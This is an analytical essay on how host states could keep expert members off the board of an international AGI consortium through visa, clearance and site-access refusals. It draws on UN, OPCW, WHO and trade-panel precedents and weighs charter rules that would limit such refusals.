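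Iran at first would not propose anyone else. DW's *Iran stands by its envoy pick* (2014) quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister as saying, the day after the visa refusal, that "we are not considering an alternative pick". Ten months after the visa refusal, Iran named another diplomat, Gholamali Khoshroo, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Names New UN Ambassador After Controversy Over Initial Candidate*. Holding out did Iran fairly little harm, because its deputy ambassador could run the mission in the meantime. An expert member of a consortium's board would probably have no deputy to fill in during a similar delay.

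On 29 August 2025 the United States announced that it was denying and revoking the visas of Palestinian officials ahead of that year's UN General Assembly. It presented the decision as a refusal to "reward terrorism". Lee's *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials ahead of UN General* (2025) reports that the decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and 80 others. FDD's *U.S. ‘Denying and Revoking Visas’ of Palestinian Authority and PLO Officials Ahead* (2025) adds that the Palestinian mission in New York received waivers.

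This time the Assembly stayed in New York and used video. On 19 September it voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let the Palestinians take part remotely "without setting a precedent" (United Nations, 2025). Abbas could send a recorded speech, which a Palestinian diplomat already in New York would introduce, and the arrangement covered only that session (UN News, 2025). The Assembly also let the Saudi crown prince address a conference by video. Video was enough for Abbas because he only had to give a speech and did not need to inspect anything.

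### Syria and the OPCW's technical expert

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to declare all its chemical weapons. The OPCW doubted that the declaration was complete, and from 2014 it sent a small Declaration Assessment Team to Damascus to resolve the gaps. The team held its 24th round of talks there in February 2021. The next round was due that spring, but Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert.

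Syria had an unusually clear duty to admit this expert, because UN Security Council resolution 2118 of September 2013 required it to accept whichever personnel the OPCW or the UN designated. Syria nevertheless asked for a replacement, and Russia supported the request in the Security Council. The OPCW replied that it chose its own experts and would not send the team without this one. In the meantime it tried to make progress by letter, but about 20 of the 24 problems that the team had raised remained unresolved.

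The OPCW eventually compromised and sent a reduced team to Syria from 17 to 22 January 2023 for what it called limited activities, nearly two years after the previous round of talks. Full rounds had resumed by 2024, but most of the problems were still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. The new government let the OPCW's Director-General visit Damascus in February 2025 and promised to cooperate.

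The OPCW had good reasons not to replace the expert. Replacing her would have shown other governments that they could remove a well-informed questioner by withholding a visa, and the new expert would have known what happened to her predecessor. But the stalemate hurt the OPCW more than it hurt Syria, because the OPCW wanted answers about missing chemical weapons and Syria could avoid giving them for as long as the team stayed away.

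### The WHO mission to Wuhan

The World Health Organization (WHO) made concessions to get its experts into China. In May 2020 its member states asked it to look for the origins of COVID-19, and that summer it agreed on terms with China for a joint study by 17 international and 17 Chinese experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2021 that China had secured the right to veto the international members. The United States had proposed three government specialists, but none of them joined the team.

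The team also entered China late. On 5 January 2021, with two members already on their way, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said he was very disappointed that China had not completed the permissions. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that the two sides were still discussing dates and that visas were not the only issue. The team reached Wuhan on 14 January and left on 10 February, spending the first two of its four weeks in the country quarantined in a hotel.

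A delay of about nine days probably made little difference to a study that began a year after the outbreak. The terms of the study mattered more, because Chinese scientists had done much of the research before the visitors arrived, and the visitors could not get the full raw data on the earliest known patients. The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but when it came out in March, Tedros said this possibility needed further investigation. In July he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the proposal.

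The WHO might have got nothing if it had insisted on choosing the team alone. But China's veto damaged the report even if China never used it, because outsiders could not tell which experts the WHO had decided not to propose. A consortium whose host had a similar power would have trouble convincing the public that its experts were independent, however good they were.

### The American visa bans of December 2025

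A government can also exclude people because it objects to their professional work. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful and illegal online content. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

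Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring American opinions. He relied on a provision that lets him exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy, so he did not need to show that any of them threatened American security. Breton compared the ban to McCarthy's witch hunts and noted that all 27 EU countries had supported the law. The Global Disinformation Index called the decision government censorship, and HateAid's leaders called it an act of repression.

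Unlike the others, Ahmed lived in the United States as a permanent resident, with an American wife and child. He sued on 24 December, and the next day a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from arresting or deporting him. People outside the country are much less likely to get such an order. A board member who already lived in the host state would therefore be somewhat safer than one who had to fly in for each meeting.

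The same month, Reuters reported that American consulates had been told to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, had worked in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. They were to consider refusing those who had taken part in censorship. Many people with experience in AI safety have done related work. Breton had promoted the EU's AI Act as a commissioner. A host state with this policy could rule out a consortium's candidate because of the experience that qualified her for the seat.

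### Visas for nuclear inspectors

The Additional Protocol gives nuclear inspectors a firmer right to a visa than the Headquarters Agreement gives UN visitors. The host must issue a multiple-entry visa within a month and renew it for as long as the inspector's designation lasts. The U.S. State Department notes that the United States had voluntarily followed similar rules for several years before it adopted its own protocol. Such a visa lets an inspector return at short notice, and a similar one would help an expert board member called to an emergency vote.

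Governments can accept the duty to issue visas more easily because they have already had three months to reject the inspector. The Headquarters Agreement gives the United States no agreed opportunity to object to a delegate or expert, so it objects through visa decisions. A right to object at the start, followed by a firm duty to issue visas, might produce fewer disputes than an unconditional right of entry. But Syria's case suggests that a clear duty will not secure visas if the host is willing to break it.

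### When the expert has to see a data centre

Suppose state C delays the visa of the engineer from state A before the consortium's vote on a large training run. If C also hosts the meeting, the board can meet elsewhere, as the General Assembly did in 1988. This would protect her right to speak and vote, but she would still need a visa to visit the data centre in C. The board could ask C to send test results to the meeting, but C would then decide which results she saw.

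Joining by video has the same weakness. Abbas only had to address an audience, but the engineer has to examine equipment and question the people who run it. An air-gapped site may not allow any outside link. Even if C made an exception, its own staff would operate the camera and could choose what the engineer saw.

Of these responses, only refusing to send a substitute could still work for a data centre, and whether it does depends on who the delay hurts. Syria could wait because it did not want the inspection. If the consortium's rules barred the training run until the engineer had inspected the site, refusing the visa would hold up C's own project, so C would have a strong reason to issue it. The tactic would fail if C wanted to slow the project down, or if the model was already running and the engineer needed to find out whether to shut it off.

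## Whether control of access amounts to a veto over membership

The OPCW would not replace the expert Syria had kept out, and its talks in Damascus stopped for more than a year. Many organisations would have sent someone else. If an AGI consortium did that whenever a government refused a visa or a clearance, governments would gain a say over its expert seats that the charter never gave them. The argument that this amounts to a veto has four premises:

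1. An expert member can't do the job without access to sites and secrets.
2. Each state decides on access person by person.
3. A refusal costs the state little and is hard for anyone to review.
4. The organisation will respond by appointing someone else.

If all four conditions hold, a state can shape the board by refusing candidates it doesn't want. It can't choose members itself, because someone else proposes them, but if it can keep refusing until it gets a candidate it likes, it has nearly the same power.

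### Working without access

UN sanctions panels suggest that experts can sometimes do their work with poor access. When the Security Council imposes an arms embargo or similar measure, it often sets up a small panel to investigate violations. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, counted nine such panels in June 2024. Their members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN hires them as consultants, not staff, to protect their independence. These experts resemble a consortium's expert members fairly closely, except that they report to governments and don't vote.

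*Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (LeBrun and Rigual, 2016) draws on accounts from 17 current and former panel members. Some governments had repeatedly refused them permission to travel, and the experts ranked obstacles to their investigations among their most pressing problems. The panels still produced reports, because smuggled weapons leave traces in several places. For example, peacekeepers may record the ammunition they find, and a government elsewhere may know who sold it.

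An air-gapped data centre leaves far less evidence outside its walls. A board member who couldn't get in could still vote on the budget and check the reasoning in a safety case, but she could not tell whether the project had left out a bad test result. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about the whole job, but about right for votes on training runs.

### Holds on UN sanctions experts

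The second premise is plainly true of visas and clearances. It is also true of the sanctions panels, where governments decide on named people as part of the appointment. The Secretary-General chooses the experts, and the Council's 15 members then acknowledge his choice by consensus, so any one of them can put a name on hold.

In 2010 the Secretariat proposed Nick Vysny, a British human rights advocate, for the panel on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and China blocked him. According to Congo Research Group's *Security Council undermines UN Group of Experts* (2010), the Congolese government objected to Vysny only because he had worked for Human Rights Watch, which had published a damaging report on the government in 2008, and it took its complaint to the Chinese. Congo had no seat on the Council, so it in effect relied on China to block him. Congo Research Group could recall only one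 earlier case, in which Russia opposed Johan Peleman for the Somalia panel because he had investigated the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout.

Russia went much further in 2021, holding up the panels for South Sudan, Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, confirmed this in a Reuters interview published in The Business Standard's *Flouting UN sanctions in Africa?*. He complained that Westerners predominated on the panels and that some experts were not impartial. Russia also had a more obvious motive. Associated Press' *UN diplomats* (2021) reports that in late June UN experts had accused Russian military instructors and government forces in the Central African Republic of indiscriminate killings and looting, which Russia denied. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wants to weaken a panel can still have a fair complaint about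 its membership.

The delay itself did damage. Inquirer's *Russia blocking work of UN sanctions committees* reports that the South Sudan panel had done no work since its mandate ran out on 1 July, three months earlier. Panel members get contracts of a year at most, and some whom LeBrun and Rigual interviewed had only seven or eight months to investigate, so a three-month hold takes up a large part of their time.

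These holds are more open than a visa refusal, although the consultations are supposed to be private and the diplomats who described Russia's holds would not give their names. The other Council members know who is objecting and to whom, so they can argue, offer something in return, or announce the objection to the press. But when a consulate leaves a visa application unprocessed, nobody outside the host government can be sure that it has objected.

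### What a refusal costs

Blocking Vysny had few consequences for China. Congo Research Group thought the Chinese could probably have been persuaded, but the United States, Britain and France did not push hard. The Americans were already quarrelling with China over trade, Iran and the Dalai Lama, and did not think a panel seat was worth another argument.

A seat on the board of an AGI consortium would matter more to the other members, so keeping someone out of it would probably harm the host more. Forethought's reasons for the United States to join include access to other countries' talent and a better chance of recruiting the best American researchers, some of whom might not want to work for a purely American government project. A host that kept turning away respected scientists would lose some of that benefit. The other members could also refuse the host's candidates at their own data centres.

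Retaliation of this kind can hurt the organisation more than the state that started the dispute. Governments elected to the Security Council for two years usually chair its sanctions committees and working groups. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the dispute over the chairs for 2026. The United States apparently opposed Colombia as chair of the Haiti sanctions committee because President Trump was at odds with Colombia's president. Colombia gave up its bid in December 2025. By then Russia and China were refusing to recognise the Iran sanctions committee, while Britain, France and the United States insisted on including it in the list of chairs. Members treat the list as a package, so the dispute over one committee left all the committees and working groups without chairs. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*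 (Massoud, 2026) reports that the Council still had no agreement on 19 August.

Unlike an independent expert, Colombia was a government seeking a chair, and it could give way without serious loss. Its case suggests that a state risks little by objecting to a single candidate, while a general fight over appointments does serious harm to everybody. A state that understood this would refuse only the one or two candidates it most wanted to stop.

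A state might also prefer to refuse individual experts rather than take more drastic measures, because governments are less likely to build a new institution when one scientist is denied a visa. In 2024 Russia ended the eight-member panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. The United States responded by promising to find another way to monitor the sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports.

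American courts almost never examine the reasons for refusing a clearance or a visa, and other countries' courts would review only their own governments' decisions. The third premise holds for an occasional refusal but weakens with each additional one.

### The security case

Governments have good reasons to decide these matters themselves, because insiders such as Fuchs do steal secrets. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. His job gave him access to the files.

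An expert board member might be a more valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service than an engineer. Most engineers know one part of a project, whereas she would visit several sites and read the safety cases, which describe how the safeguards work and where they are weak. A government can't get back a stolen copy of a model's weights. Forethought accepts that bringing in more countries could make the project harder to secure than a purely American one.

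A government may also know something that it can't reveal. American codebreakers identified Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, as a spy from decrypted Soviet messages. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, largely because a trial would have exposed the decrypts. If Hall had applied for a seat on an international board that year, the United States would have been right to keep him out but couldn't have safely explained why.

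The stakes also justify a good deal of caution. Suppose one of 60 candidates is a spy and a government refuses the six it trusts least. It turns away at least five honest people and may still miss the spy. Most governments would accept that if the secrets were valuable enough. The honest candidates lose an appointment they had no right to, and they can still work elsewhere.

All this supports letting governments refuse some people without publishing the evidence. But the secrecy that protects informants also lets a government hide its real reason for a refusal. If the United States had refused Hall for being a spy and another physicist for being a nuisance, outsiders could not have told the two refusals apart. Security was also the stated reason for taking away Oppenheimer's clearance. The security case is also weaker for some permissions than for others. It can justify keeping a person away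 from the model weights, but it does little to justify refusing her a visa for a meeting where nobody will discuss secrets.

### Whether a substitute is as good

When a state refuses someone, organisations usually choose a replacement, as the IAEA's rules require. The OPCW resisted doing so with Syria, but an organisation with urgent work rarely has a reason to leave a post empty.

The state can reply that this does no harm if the substitute is equally competent. Several of the panel members interviewed by LeBrun and Rigual expressed views that support this reply. They thought that diplomatic and investigative skills mattered most and that a new member could learn much of the technical side on the job. One even preferred an unskilled colleague who cooperated to a skilled one who didn't. If they are right, the pool of acceptable people is larger than a list of the leading specialists suggests.

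But the same interviews give reasons to doubt it. One senior expert said some panels need highly refined technical skills while others need only a general knowledge of small arms. Experts who took over mid-term found it hard to pick up their predecessor's contacts, and often never met them. A few respondents thought the supply of qualified arms experts was shrinking, partly because governments had kept some from serving and partly because the UN has to balance nationalities, regions and sexes.

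Judging a safety case is probably closer to the technical end of this range. In an emergency, a board member would have no time to learn on the job. Iran's removal of inspectors in 2023 also showed that a few people can hold much of an inspectorate's experience.

A substitute can also be just as skilled and still differ in the way that matters to the state. If Vysny's replacement had known as much about eastern Congo as he did but had never worked for a human rights organisation, Congo would still have got what it wanted.

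### Candidates who soften their views

Refusals may also influence people whom no state has refused. An AI researcher who hopes for a seat can see which candidates get visas and clearances. If outspoken candidates don't get them, she may decide not to publish a critical paper. A state would then be shaping the board without having refused her, and there would be no way to count such cases.

The closest evidence comes from experts who had already been appointed. The UN panel on Iran's first report was blocked in 2011. After that, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Lessons learned from the work of the UN Panel of Experts* (2016), which draws on a workshop with former members, the panel had to balance its reports very carefully if it wanted anyone to see them. The former members saw some benefit in this, because expecting political attacks made them more precise, but they said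 it also led people to question the panel's impartiality.

Reappointment gives governments another chance to influence who serves on a panel. Panel members hold one-year contracts and must interview again for each further year. According to the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, this makes it possible to drop weak performers, but some experts think it compromises their independence. Some of LeBrun and Rigual's respondents said that governments had blocked an expert's reappointment in retaliation, or had pressed panels to soften their findings. LeBrun and Rigual note that public information can't confirm these claims.

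It is reasonable to infer that candidates soften their views before they are appointed, because they have less protection than serving members and just as much to lose, but none of this establishes that they do. The effect would be hard to detect. A researcher could compare what people published before and after they became contenders for a seat, but that would miss anyone who had been careful from the start and anyone who never sought one because they expected a refusal.

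This behaviour can be harmless. A candidate who stops insulting a host government but keeps publishing her test results has given up nothing the board needs. It becomes harmful when she changes what she would conclude from the evidence, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether she has changed her conclusions or only her tone.

### How many candidates would remain

Refusals could quickly use up a small field of candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people in the world are qualified for an expert seat and that nine states must each admit a member before she can do the whole job. Nine is the number of founding members in MacAskill's plan, which spreads its data centres across their territories.

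Suppose nine states each refuse 10% of a field of 60 candidates, independently of one another. About 23 candidates (60 × 0.9⁹) would remain. Together the states would have excluded more than 60% of the field, though none was especially strict.

| Assumption | Candidates left out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nine states, each refusing 10% independently | About 23 |
| Nine states, each refusing 20% independently | About 8 |
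| Three states, each refusing 10% independently | About 44 |
| Nine states, all refusing the same 10% | 54 |
| Nine states, each refusing a different 10% | 6 |

At 20%, eight people remain for a board with, say, seven expert seats. One more refusal would leave one candidate per seat, so the state would effectively be choosing the board.

The number of states that decide on each candidate matters as much as how strict they are. If the board divided the sites among its experts so that each member needed access to only three countries, about 44 candidates would remain for any one set of three. A consortium with all its data centres in one country would face even fewer refusals, but a single government would make most of the decisions.

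In practice, governments' refusals are unlikely to be independent. The Five Eyes countries exchange intelligence, so a doubt raised in London about a candidate will probably reach Washington and Canberra. Governments also look for the same warning signs, such as close relatives in a hostile country or undeclared money, and they do one another favours, as China did for Congo. Their lists of refused candidates therefore overlap, which leaves more people in the pool than independent refusals would.

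The lists won't match completely either, because each government has its own enemies and critics. A researcher who has embarrassed the Dutch government may be acceptable to Japan. Among allies, the true figure is therefore probably between 23 and 54. If the nine states formed three groups of three, and the states in each group always refused the same people, the figure would be about 44, the same as for three independent states.

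Refusals by rival states could shrink the pool of candidates more than independent refusals would. In a project with both the United States and China, each might refuse mainly the people the other trusted most, so their lists would hardly overlap. In the extreme case, if nine states each refused a different six people from a pool of 60, only six would remain.

A state that refuses a whole nationality can exclude as many candidates as several states making separate refusals. If 24 of 60 candidates were citizens of one country and the host barred them all, 36 would remain, about as many as if five states had each independently refused 10% of the candidates.

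### Empty seats and the vote

A state that can keep a seat empty until after the vote may not need to change who fills it. Suppose the board has seven expert seats and any four experts can block a training run. If a host state keeps two experts out, four of the remaining five must object to block the run.

Suppose also that each expert has a 60% chance of recognising a particular danger, and that they judge independently. A full board would then block the run about 71% of the time, and a board of five about 34% of the time. Filling the two empty seats with milder experts, each with only a 30% chance of objecting, would bring the board back to full size but raise its chance of blocking the run to only about 53%, well below that of the board the consortium first chose.

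These figures assume that the state excludes people without knowing how they will vote. If it does know, one exclusion can be enough. When exactly four of the seven members would object to the run, excluding one of them leaves three objectors, and the run goes ahead. Excluding two members who would have approved the run does not change the outcome.

Vacancies favour whichever side gets its way when the board fails to act, so the same tactic could also help a state that wanted to slow the project down. If the charter required four expert votes to approve a run, two empty seats would mean that four of the remaining five experts had to agree.

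The Security Council's missing chairs suggest what longer vacancies do, although those posts belong to governments and nobody lost a vote. In the meantime, the country holding the Council's rotating monthly presidency did the urgent work, processing exemption requests and holding meetings on the experts' reports. But the committees stopped receiving briefings from their experts between reports. Because of the previous round of delays, the working group on children and armed conflict had only half of 2025 to negotiate. It adopted conclusions on one country report, against a usual aim of 14 in two years, and seven more from that year were still waiting. Security Council Report adds that some members apparently did not want the stopgap to work too well, because that would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs. A consortium that arranged temporary cover for an excluded expert could run into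 the same problem.

### A member who votes without the evidence

A government can also let an expert take her seat but deny her the papers or the site visit. The pool of candidates doesn't shrink and the board has no vacancy, so the calculations above don't cover this case.

A board member who is denied access depends on other people's accounts, as the UN panel on Iran often did. The panel had no regular access to specialised laboratories, so it relied on member governments and outside experts to assess Iran-bound goods that states had seized. On Iran's ballistic missiles, it often had to use official statements or outside experts. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's account, this dependence may have influenced the panel's analysis. The panel only wrote reports, but on a consortium's board the same dependence could decide a vote.

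Under some voting rules, an uninformed member does more harm than an empty seat. Suppose the seven experts decide by a simple majority of votes cast. If a host excludes two of them, objections from three of the remaining five stop the run. If the host instead seats those two but shows them only the project's own summary, and they trust it and vote in favour, stopping the run takes objections from four of the five who have seen the evidence.

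The result changes if the two members vote against any run whose evidence they have not seen, as Hastings-Woodhouse's rule would encourage them to do. Then it takes only two objections from the other five to block the run. A host that wanted the run to go ahead would have to show the two members the evidence or keep them off the board, and keeping them off would at least leave a visible vacancy.

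## Rules that would limit a state's power to refuse an expert

A consortium's charter could restrict when governments may refuse an expert, and it could also change what the board does after a refusal. A government can break a rule about access by keeping the expert out, but it would find it much harder to break a rule about how the board counts votes, because the other members do the counting.

### Deadlines for objecting

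A charter could copy the rule of deemed acceptance from the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did not object to an expert's name within, say, 30 days would be treated as having accepted her.

A government that wants to block an expert can object on the last day of the 30-day objection period, or accept her name and never decide on her clearance. It could also delay the start of that period if, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the period began only when the government acknowledged receiving the name. The convention gives governments only an hour to acknowledge notice of an inspection. A charter could set a similar deadline for acknowledging names, or start the period on the day the consortium sends the name.

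Under deemed acceptance, a state that misses the deadline to respond is treated as having accepted the nominee. This adds little security risk if the state's silence counts only as approval of the nomination. If it also counted as a security clearance, one official's missed deadline could give an uninvestigated person access to secret papers. The consortium would therefore have to finish its own checks before submitting a name.

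### A fixed number of objections

Under a cap, each state could refuse only a set number of candidates and would give its reasons in confidence. Suppose each of nine states may refuse two of the 60 candidates in the earlier example. They could remove at most 18 candidates (9 × 2), leaving at least 42, compared with about 23 if each state independently refused 10% of the field.

The cap on refusals has to apply for the whole life of the candidate list. If it reset every year, nine states could remove 54 of the 60 candidates in three years. Dropping a serving member would also have to count toward the cap, or states would accept people in order to drop them later.

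The best precedent is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico replaced in 2020. Its Annex 1901.2 set up five-member panels to review certain trade rulings. The three countries kept a roster of at least 75 people, with at least 25 chosen by each country, and nobody on it could take instructions from a government. Each side in a dispute appointed two panelists and could reject up to four of the other side's candidates without giving a reason. They did this simultaneously and in confidence, so neither could react to the other's choices and rejected candidates were not publicly embarrassed. If a government failed to appoint a panelist in time, one was drawn by lot from its own candidates on the roster. The two sides had until day 55 to agree on the fifth panelist. If they couldn't, they drew lots to decide which side would choose one by day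 61.

Another part of the *North American Free Trade Agreement* allowed such challenges only against people who were not on an agreed roster. This rule would protect experts better, since governments would already have had their chance to object when they drew up the roster. But it works only if the roster exists. Mexico asked for a panel on its sugar exports in 2000 and never got one, because the United States did not appoint panelists and there was no agreed roster to draw them from by lot. A consortium should therefore let each state add names to the roster without the others' consent, as states could with the 75-person roster.

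States can evade a cap by coordinating their objections. Nine governments acting together could use all 18 of their objections on the best-known critics in the field. A government that has used up its objections can still refuse visas, unless the charter counts visa refusals toward the cap.

The cap also does little to protect a seat that requires rare expertise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research towards superintelligence. Far fewer could judge a safety case for a new kind of model. If only six people were qualified, three states with two objections each could exclude all of them.

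The added security risk is that a state may have already used its two objections when it has good evidence against a third candidate. It would need another way to present that evidence, such as a review panel.

### A vetting office and an appeal panel

The consortium could employ its own investigators to vet experts instead of relying on each expert's home government. They would interview the candidate, ask governments for records and make one decision that every member state had to accept. A candidate or government that disagreed could appeal to an independent panel.

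No international organisation has vetted people for another country's most valuable secrets in this way. The European Commission comes fairly close, but it can't authorise anyone whose national authority objects. The appeal panel has better precedents. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaida sanctions list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee votes unanimously to keep the name or one member refers the case to the full Council. Several governments have agreed to show the Ombudsperson classified material, though none has to.

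Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar body for staff of an American AGI project who dissent on safety. She bases it on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three reviews each dissent. Ideally, the panel members have expertise in the issue and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command. Dissenters can stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

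In a clearance appeal, the expert would need a representative who could see the secret evidence withheld from her. British courts have used such representatives, called special advocates, since the late 1990s. Once special advocates have read the secret material, they normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent, so they may not learn that she has an innocent explanation.

A government could get round the office by withholding records from it, and the panel by claiming the evidence is too sensitive for even the panel to see. It could also ignore the ruling. In Canada an independent committee could examine the secret file behind a refused clearance, but the Supreme Court held in *Thomson v. Canada* (1992) that the government did not have to follow the committee's recommendation.

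The office would also be an obvious target for spies. Vetting files record people's debts, illnesses and affairs, which makes them useful for blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A consortium would hold far fewer files, but they would cover the people who oversee its most dangerous work.

### Clearance through a second member state

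Under a second-sponsor rule, an expert whose own government refused to clear her could ask another member state to investigate and vouch for her. The other member states would have to treat that state's clearance as if her own government had granted it.

Joseph Rotblat's case is a partial precedent for one country vouching for another's citizen. It is only partial because Poland, his own country, had not refused to clear him. All the scientists whom Britain sent to Los Alamos were supposed to be British subjects, but Rotblat did not want to change his nationality, and General Groves waived the requirement in 1944. American security officers later suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, apparently without good grounds.

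Her own government could respond by withholding its records on her from the sponsor or cancelling her passport. It could also pressure the sponsor, and most governments would not quarrel with an ally over one scientist. The rule would probably work best for someone who had lived in the sponsoring state for years, because that state would have its own records on her and perhaps reasons to want her on the board.

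The main security risk is that a bad candidate applies to one state after another until she finds a lenient one. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of detecting a particular spy and their checks are independent. The spy then has a 20% chance of getting through with one attempt, 36% with two and about 87% with nine. The charter should therefore allow only one further attempt after a refusal, and require the government that refused her to give the sponsor its reasons in confidence.

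### Access by virtue of office

The charter could instead entitle every board member to access by virtue of her seat, just as members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance. She would sign a binding secrecy agreement, and the member states would then have to show her whatever she needed for a vote.

NAFTA had a rule much like this. Under *Annex 1901.2*, once a panelist signed the undertaking, the importing country had to grant access to the confidential information it covered. A panelist who refused to sign lost the seat. Panelists had immunity from lawsuits over their official acts, but not for breaking the undertaking, and each country had to enforce the penalties against anyone within its jurisdiction. A consortium could copy that enforcement duty to deal with an expert who goes home and leaks another member's secrets there. The precedent is weak because these were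 mostly business secrets, and no government was handing over material that could endanger its security.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is the closest in the AGI literature to a rule limiting a state's power to refuse an expert. It would give board members the same access as on-site contractors, but her board would answer to only one government.

A host that wanted to keep evidence from a member could still send only a summary, or deliver 2,000 pages the night before the vote. A rule that the board can't vote until every member has had the papers for ten days would prevent the late delivery, but it would not help if the host concealed that a document existed.

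Access by office adds more security risk than the other rules because a spy who wins a seat can request any material. Vetting members before appointment and limiting their access to what a vote requires both reduce this risk. A member can judge most safety cases without a copy of the model's weights.

### Incumbents who stay

An incumbency rule would keep a member in her seat after her term ended, until her successor had the necessary clearance, visa and site passes. A state could no longer create a vacancy by processing the successor slowly. Judges of the International Court of Justice similarly stay on until the UN fills their places, and they finish the cases they have begun.

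The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization had no general rule allowing members to stay until they were replaced. It had seven seats and needed three members to hear an appeal. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and in December 2019 the number of members fell to one. The Appellate Body had allowed members to finish appeals after their terms ended, but the United States objected to that as well. Blocking appointments would have achieved much less if members had been able to stay.

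Governments still create and use such tribunals. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* notes that several large regional trade agreements since then provide for binding dispute panels, and that three of the four cases the European Union has brought under its own regional agreements since January 2019 have reached a panel. Governments apparently accept appointment rules that constrain them when they expect to need the panel themselves.

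Under an incumbency rule, a state could keep a member it liked by blocking every successor. Limiting the extension to one year would reduce this problem, but the seat would become vacant if the dispute lasted longer. The state could also suspend the incumbent's own access. The security risk is modest as long as the vetting office rechecks anyone who stays on.

### Votes that adjust to vacancies

In the earlier example, the host kept out two of seven experts, which cut the board's chance of blocking a dangerous training run from about 71% to 34% because the charter still required four objections. If the requirement fell in proportion to the number of experts, to three out of five, the chance would be about 68%.

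This works less well if the host knows how people will vote. If four members would object and the host excludes two of them, only two objectors remain and the rule requires three. The charter could instead count each seat that a state wrongly emptied as an objection, and then the remaining two would be enough. But that would make blocking very easy in ordinary cases (about 91% in this example), and a state that wanted delay could exclude a member who supported the run and gain an objection. This provision should probably apply only after an independent panel finds that the state had no good reason for the exclusion.

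*Annex 1901.2* had a simpler rule. Its panels decided by majority with all five members voting, and if a member could no longer serve, the panel stopped work until a substitute arrived. Such a pause is fairly safe before a training run has begun, but it would be dangerous if a model were already running and the board had to decide whether to shut it off. A charter should therefore let the members who are present order a shutdown, however many seats are empty.

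### Visas and a second venue

The host could promise each member a multiple-entry visa for her whole term, issued when she takes her seat. The Additional Protocol has a similar rule for inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that has been notified that an inspection team is coming must ensure the team's immediate entry and, where necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours.

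The host can still cancel a board member's visa after issuing it, or turn the member away at the border. The charter could name a second venue in advance and require the meeting to move there automatically whenever the host kept a member out. The General Assembly had to vote to move its debate to Geneva in 1988, and a board controlled by the host might not vote to move.

The second venue would need copies of the papers to be useful. The American Additional Protocol offers a model. If the United States can't let inspectors into certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the Agency's needs by other means without delay, as the U.S. State Department explains. But keeping papers in a second place raises the risk of theft. The host may also refuse to let its most secret papers leave the country, and those may be the most important ones. Giving the expert a visa adds less risk,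 since the host can limit her travel to the meeting place and the data centre.

### A commitment not to replace her

The charter could forbid the consortium from nominating a substitute for anyone a state refuses without good reason. Refusing an expert would then leave the seat empty instead of bringing in someone more agreeable to the state. The OPCW chose not to nominate a substitute when Syria refused its technical expert a visa. A charter rule would be more reliable than leaving the choice to the consortium's leaders, because when pressed to fill the post they could truthfully say they had no power to do so.

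The appeal panel would have to decide what counts as a good reason for refusing an expert, because a state that decided this itself could justify any refusal. A state could still get around the commitment by inventing a plausible security concern or by being willing to leave the seat empty. The second possibility is more serious, so the commitment needs a voting rule that disadvantages a state that causes a vacancy.

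The security risk is indirect. The board may lack an expert it needs during a year-long dispute, though nobody gains access to anything.

### Whether the host has to keep its promises

| Rule | What it protects | Can it work without the host's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed acceptance | Her name | No |
| Capped objections | The pool of candidates | Partly; the host can still lock its doors |
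| Vetting office and appeal | Her clearance | Not for the host's own secrets |
| Second sponsor | Her clearance against her own government | Yes, unless her own government is the host |
| Access by office | Papers and site visits | No |
| Incumbents stay | The seat | Yes, but not their access to the host's sites |
| Adjusted voting | The effect of her absence | Yes |
| Visa and second venue | Attendance | The second venue can; the visa can't |
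| No replacement | The seat | Yes |

If the host broke its promises, it would violate international law, but its own courts might not enforce them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if Congress has made it part of domestic law or the treaty shows that it was meant to take effect directly. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. An expert who lost her clearance in the United States would face a second obstacle because, under *Egan* and *Lee*, courts there won't examine clearance decisions.

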